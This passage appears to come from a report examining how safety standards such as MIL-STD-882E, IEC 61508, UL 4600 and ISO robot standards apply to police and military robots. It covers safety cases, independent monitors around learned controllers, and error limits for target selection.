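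### The Pentagon's risk table

The US military's main safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). An amended version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now in force and applies to any defence system, including armed robots.

Engineers first put each danger in one of four severity categories. A possible death or a loss of $10 million or more is "catastrophic". An injury that makes someone miss a day of work is "marginal". They then choose a probability level, from "frequent" down to "improbable", with "eliminated" for dangers that no longer exist. A table combines severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

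The risk level depends on whether engineers count the chance of a death per encounter or over the robot's whole life. The standard generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, but each programme documents its own numerical definitions. Suppose the patrol robot causes just under one fatal collision per million encounters. A death is then improbable in any one encounter, so the risk is Medium. But a robot that meets 200 people a day for ten years has 730,000 encounters and about an even chance of killing somebody. That makes a death at least "occasional" over the robot's life, so the risk is High.

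The robot can enter service even with a High risk, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". A user representative must agree before an official accepts a Serious or High risk, but nobody represents bystanders in that decision.

The standard is more useful on how to reduce a danger. Engineers should remove it by design if they can, otherwise make it less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings, and rely on training last. Making the patrol robot drive slowly past parked vans is therefore better than fitting a beeper, and a beeper is better than telling electricians to keep clear. But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard gives little detail on which measures each level of risk requires, and suggests borrowing them from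 the car industry.

Engineers assess software separately because they can't work out its failure rate from past records, as they can for a brake. Instead, they look at how much harm the software could do and how much control it has. Software goes in the highest control category if nothing else can stop it in time, and in the next one down if an independent safety mechanism has time to act.

Adding a safety monitor could therefore move the patrol robot's learned layer down one category. But if the software could cause a death, both categories require the same work: an analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests. Reading the code reveals little about a neural network. A programme that skips any of this work must record a High risk, which an official may then accept. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a working group had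 found 62 gaps in the standard.

### Failure rates for the brakes

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on how often a safety function, such as braking before the robot hits someone, may fail dangerously. Engineers work out how much the function has to reduce the risk, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that works continuously may fail dangerously at most about once in 100,000 hours. Each higher level cuts that rate by a factor of ten, to once in 100 million hours at level 4.

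A fleet of 1,000 patrol robots running day and night would operate for 8.76 million hours a year. At the level 2 limit, the braking function would fail about nine times a year across the fleet, and at the level 3 limit about once. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because nobody would be in the robot's way at the time.

These rates cover random hardware faults, such as a broken wire. For software, the standard requires particular methods of design and checking, which get stricter at higher levels. The standard doesn't help much with the glass door, because the robot can drive into it even when the laser and the brakes are working perfectly.

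Independent organisations such as Germany's TÜVs often assess parts against IEC 61508, according to the consultancy Gofore (2025). A maker can therefore buy a laser scanner that one of them has already checked, but the certificate doesn't cover whether the maker mounts the scanner too high to detect a child.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one. The vote on its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The new edition will add requirements on common-cause failures and on the independence of the people who check safety work. Both would help an assessor of layered control. The new edition mostly refers engineers to outside guidance on AI. It also leaves deliberate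 attacks largely to security standards, so an army would need more than IEC 61508 to show that a robot is safe against an enemy.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

There is still little outside guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report covers both AI that performs a safety function and layered control, in which conventional safety functions restrain equipment controlled by AI.

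The guidance sorts AI by how it affects safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a scale that runs from level A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to level D, where AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have sufficiently separated the two and limited what the AI can do. At this level, engineers can use existing safety methods, and the AI may keep learning in service.

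The patrol robot's learned layer could fall at either end of the scale. If a monitor brakes using laser distances alone and the learned layer cannot override it, the learned layer might qualify as level D for collisions. But if the robot brakes only when its network recognises a person, that network is part of the safety function and belongs at A1. A maker who wants the easier level D classification has to show that the monitor works independently of the learned layer.

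ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into requirements in TS 22440. The first part will cover both arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists 11 April 2026 as the date comments closed on a draft of the third part, which contains examples. In October, the hydrogen paper still described the standard as under development.

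Aircraft already have a standard for layered control, ASTM F3269, last revised in 2021. It describes how to put a trusted monitor and a backup around a function too complicated to verify fully. The makers of a police drone could follow it, while the maker of a ground robot could borrow the design but would have to work out separately what counts as a safe stop.

### Standards for robots

The standards written for robots mostly leave out police and military machines. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers robots that come into contact with people, excludes military robots and robots used by public forces such as the police. A second edition was in its final draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. ISO summarizes it as covering professional and commercial uses and excluding industrial and medical ones, so it may include some private security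 robots.

ISO 25785-1, a standard for legged and other self-balancing robots, is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, although Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots at Figure AI, writes that it came out in May 2025. The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out, and gives military robots as an example of machines used elsewhere. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls. The draft would therefore not cover a police robot dog on a public street, whether the robot walked by itself or under remote control.

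A robot that balances can fall over when it loses power. Cutting the motors stops a wheeled patrol robot, but it could make a heavy legged robot fall on the person it was meant to avoid.

UL 4600 requires the maker of an autonomous product to write a safety case, the kind of written argument that Waymo uses before each release, and to have someone independent assess it. The standard was written mainly for self-driving vehicles, and its third edition appeared in 2023.

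| Standard | What it asks for | Who checks | Armed or police robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, amended 2023 | A ranking for each risk and a signature accepting it | The programme office and the accepting official | Covers military robots, armed or not |
| IEC 61508, 2010 | Failure limits and strict design methods | Assessors, with more independence at higher levels | Usable for brakes and interlocks |
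| ASTM F3269, 2021 | A monitor and backup around a complex function | An aviation regulator, where it accepts the method | Drones and other aircraft only |
| UL 4600, 2023 | A safety case | An independent assessor | Written mainly for vehicles, but a buyer could require it |
| ISO 13482, 2014 | Protection of people near the robot | The maker or a hired certifier | Excludes both |
| ISO 25785-1, draft | Safety of self-balancing robots | Nobody yet | Industrial sites only |
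| ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024 | Nothing binding | Nobody | Useful as guidance for both |

Even before a standard is written for its robots, a police department could require in its contract that the brakes meet IEC 61508 and that an assessor it chooses approve a safety case. The department would still have to decide how many collisions are acceptable.

### A safety case for the patrol robot

A small safety case for the unarmed robot might start with this claim: in daylight and on dry ground, the robot hits fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who come into view at least 3.5 metres ahead. The argument is that the rule-based layer limits the harm whatever the learned layer does:

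1. The laser scanner detects anyone in the robot's path before they are 3.4 metres away.
2. The monitor orders the robot to brake at that distance.
3. The brakes stop the robot in time, even if the person is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second.
4. The learned layer cannot cancel the order to brake.

Each step needs its own evidence. Trials with dummies support the first, and a formal check of the braking rule supports the second. Engineers can test the third by measuring the brakes on the site's own surfaces, and the fourth by making the learned layer command full speed and checking whether the robot still stops. Completing 2,995 trials of the whole robot without a collision would support the figure of one in 1,000, if the trials resemble the robot's real work.

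A reviewer might ask about an electrician lying on the ground to reach a cable. The scanner's beam would pass over the electrician, so the first step would be false and the claim would fail, even though the other three steps are sound. Engineers call this kind of challenge a defeater. More proofs about the braking rule would not resolve it, and neither would the 2,995 trials if every dummy was upright.

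The maker could fit a lower scanner and test it with dummies lying down, or it could narrow the claim to people who are upright. Narrowing the claim would fix the argument, but it would not make the robot safer unless somebody reliably keeps the robot away from people on the ground.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar argument for cars. The strength of that argument is limited by the share of the learned component's failures that the car's monitor detects.

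### Arguing towards the wanted answer

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved. They tend to collect evidence for the claim and stop once they have enough. They can also choose a claim that is easy to support. UL 4600 sets no acceptable collision rate, so the patrol robot's maker could change its claimed rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 and present an equally well-structured argument.

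Britain's armed forces have experienced this problem. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The project's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

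Supporters of safety cases reply that the reviewer's job is to look for defeaters. Assurance 2.0, a method that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to cars, makes this search part of writing the case, so the case records each doubt and its answer. This is a good answer if the reviewer has the time, the data and the power to refuse approval. The Nimrod review suggests that hiring an independent reviewer achieves little without these. A reviewer could also list defeaters before reading the maker's answers, and give the list to the test team to try on the real robot.

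Replacing safety cases with a fixed checklist would not solve the problem, because whoever writes the checklist also has to foresee every danger. A safety case is a written argument, so an outsider can at least see which assumption to challenge.

### The missing pass mark

None of these standards sets a limit on how often a robot may mistake a person it must not use force against for one it may. IEC 61508 can cover the firing interlock, since "no shot without a valid approval" is an ordinary safety function, but it cannot be used to determine whether the guard should have approved the shot.

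MIL-STD-882E comes closest to covering such a robot. It covers unintentional deaths, which should include the death of an electrician whom the robot mistook for an intruder. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the 2023 amendment also added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify any requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon's examples of useful features included calling off a weapon after launch and adjusting the size of its explosion. These features can limit the damage from a wrong decision, but they don't measure how often the weapon makes one. The new definition also covers only harm during hostilities, so it would not apply to an electrician shot at a domestic base in peacetime.

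A standard could set a pass mark for the parts of the decision that testers can measure, such as telling armed people from unarmed ones at a stated distance. But one error rate would not suit every place. Suppose a legislature allows a robot to flag at most one unarmed person for every ten armed people it flags, and the robot's classifier finds 99% of armed people. Among 100,000 people, the limits would be:

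| Armed people | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people it may flag | Highest permitted error rate for unarmed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 990 | about 1 in 90 |

Testers would need about 30,000 error-free trials to support the first rate, but only about 270 to support the second. The same rule would permit about 100 times as many mistakes in the second location. A sensible standard would therefore limit both the total number and the share of people wrongly flagged.

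Setting the right answers for a test is a harder problem. Testers know which actors are carrying rifles, but experts may disagree about whether a man lowering his rifle is surrendering. Testers could show recorded scenes to a panel of military lawyers and experienced soldiers, score the robot on the scenes where the panel agreed, and require it to hold its fire in the rest. A robot that failed the clear cases would be unfit for use, but passing them would not show that it could make lawful decisions in war, where it would also have to recognise which cases were unclear.

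A standards committee could agree on the test scenes and the scoring, but it has no obvious right to decide how many people a robot may wrongly select for attack. ISO and IEC leave a similar question open when they define tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context. The committee could define how to measure these errors and let the legislature set the limit.

### Model cards and shared tests

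ARI, the group that wants a minimum time for human decisions, also wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. Each system would have to demonstrate privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. The seller would record the results on a model card, a standard document describing what the system can and cannot do. The card would list gaps in the training data, the conditions under which testers validated the system, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified.

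ARI's best example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Its early training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until engineers added images from there. With a model card, commanders would have known about this limitation before they tried the system.

The proposal would give buyers information that they often lack, but it specifies no error limit or independent certifier. If the maker alone fills in the card, it could contain the same bias as a bad safety case. The Pentagon also often pays a company to develop a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so the first card might describe only a prototype. The contract should therefore require a new card, checked by outside testers, for each version that enters service.

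Shared evaluation protocols, which Cummings wants for AI weapons, would make the cards easier to compare. If every laboratory used the same distances, lighting and definition of a mistake, a buyer could tell whether one robot was better than another or had been given an easier test. Kolhar belongs to a group at the engineering body IEEE that is writing a standard for verifying autonomous systems. A protocol for decisions about people would also need some test scenes that are kept secret.

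Reports from the field could show whether robots with good test scores make fewer mistakes in use. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a draft law under which military staff and contractors could report AI systems that cause or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or that operate outside their approved limits. If robots with similar scores had very different records, the committee would know that its test was measuring the wrong thing.
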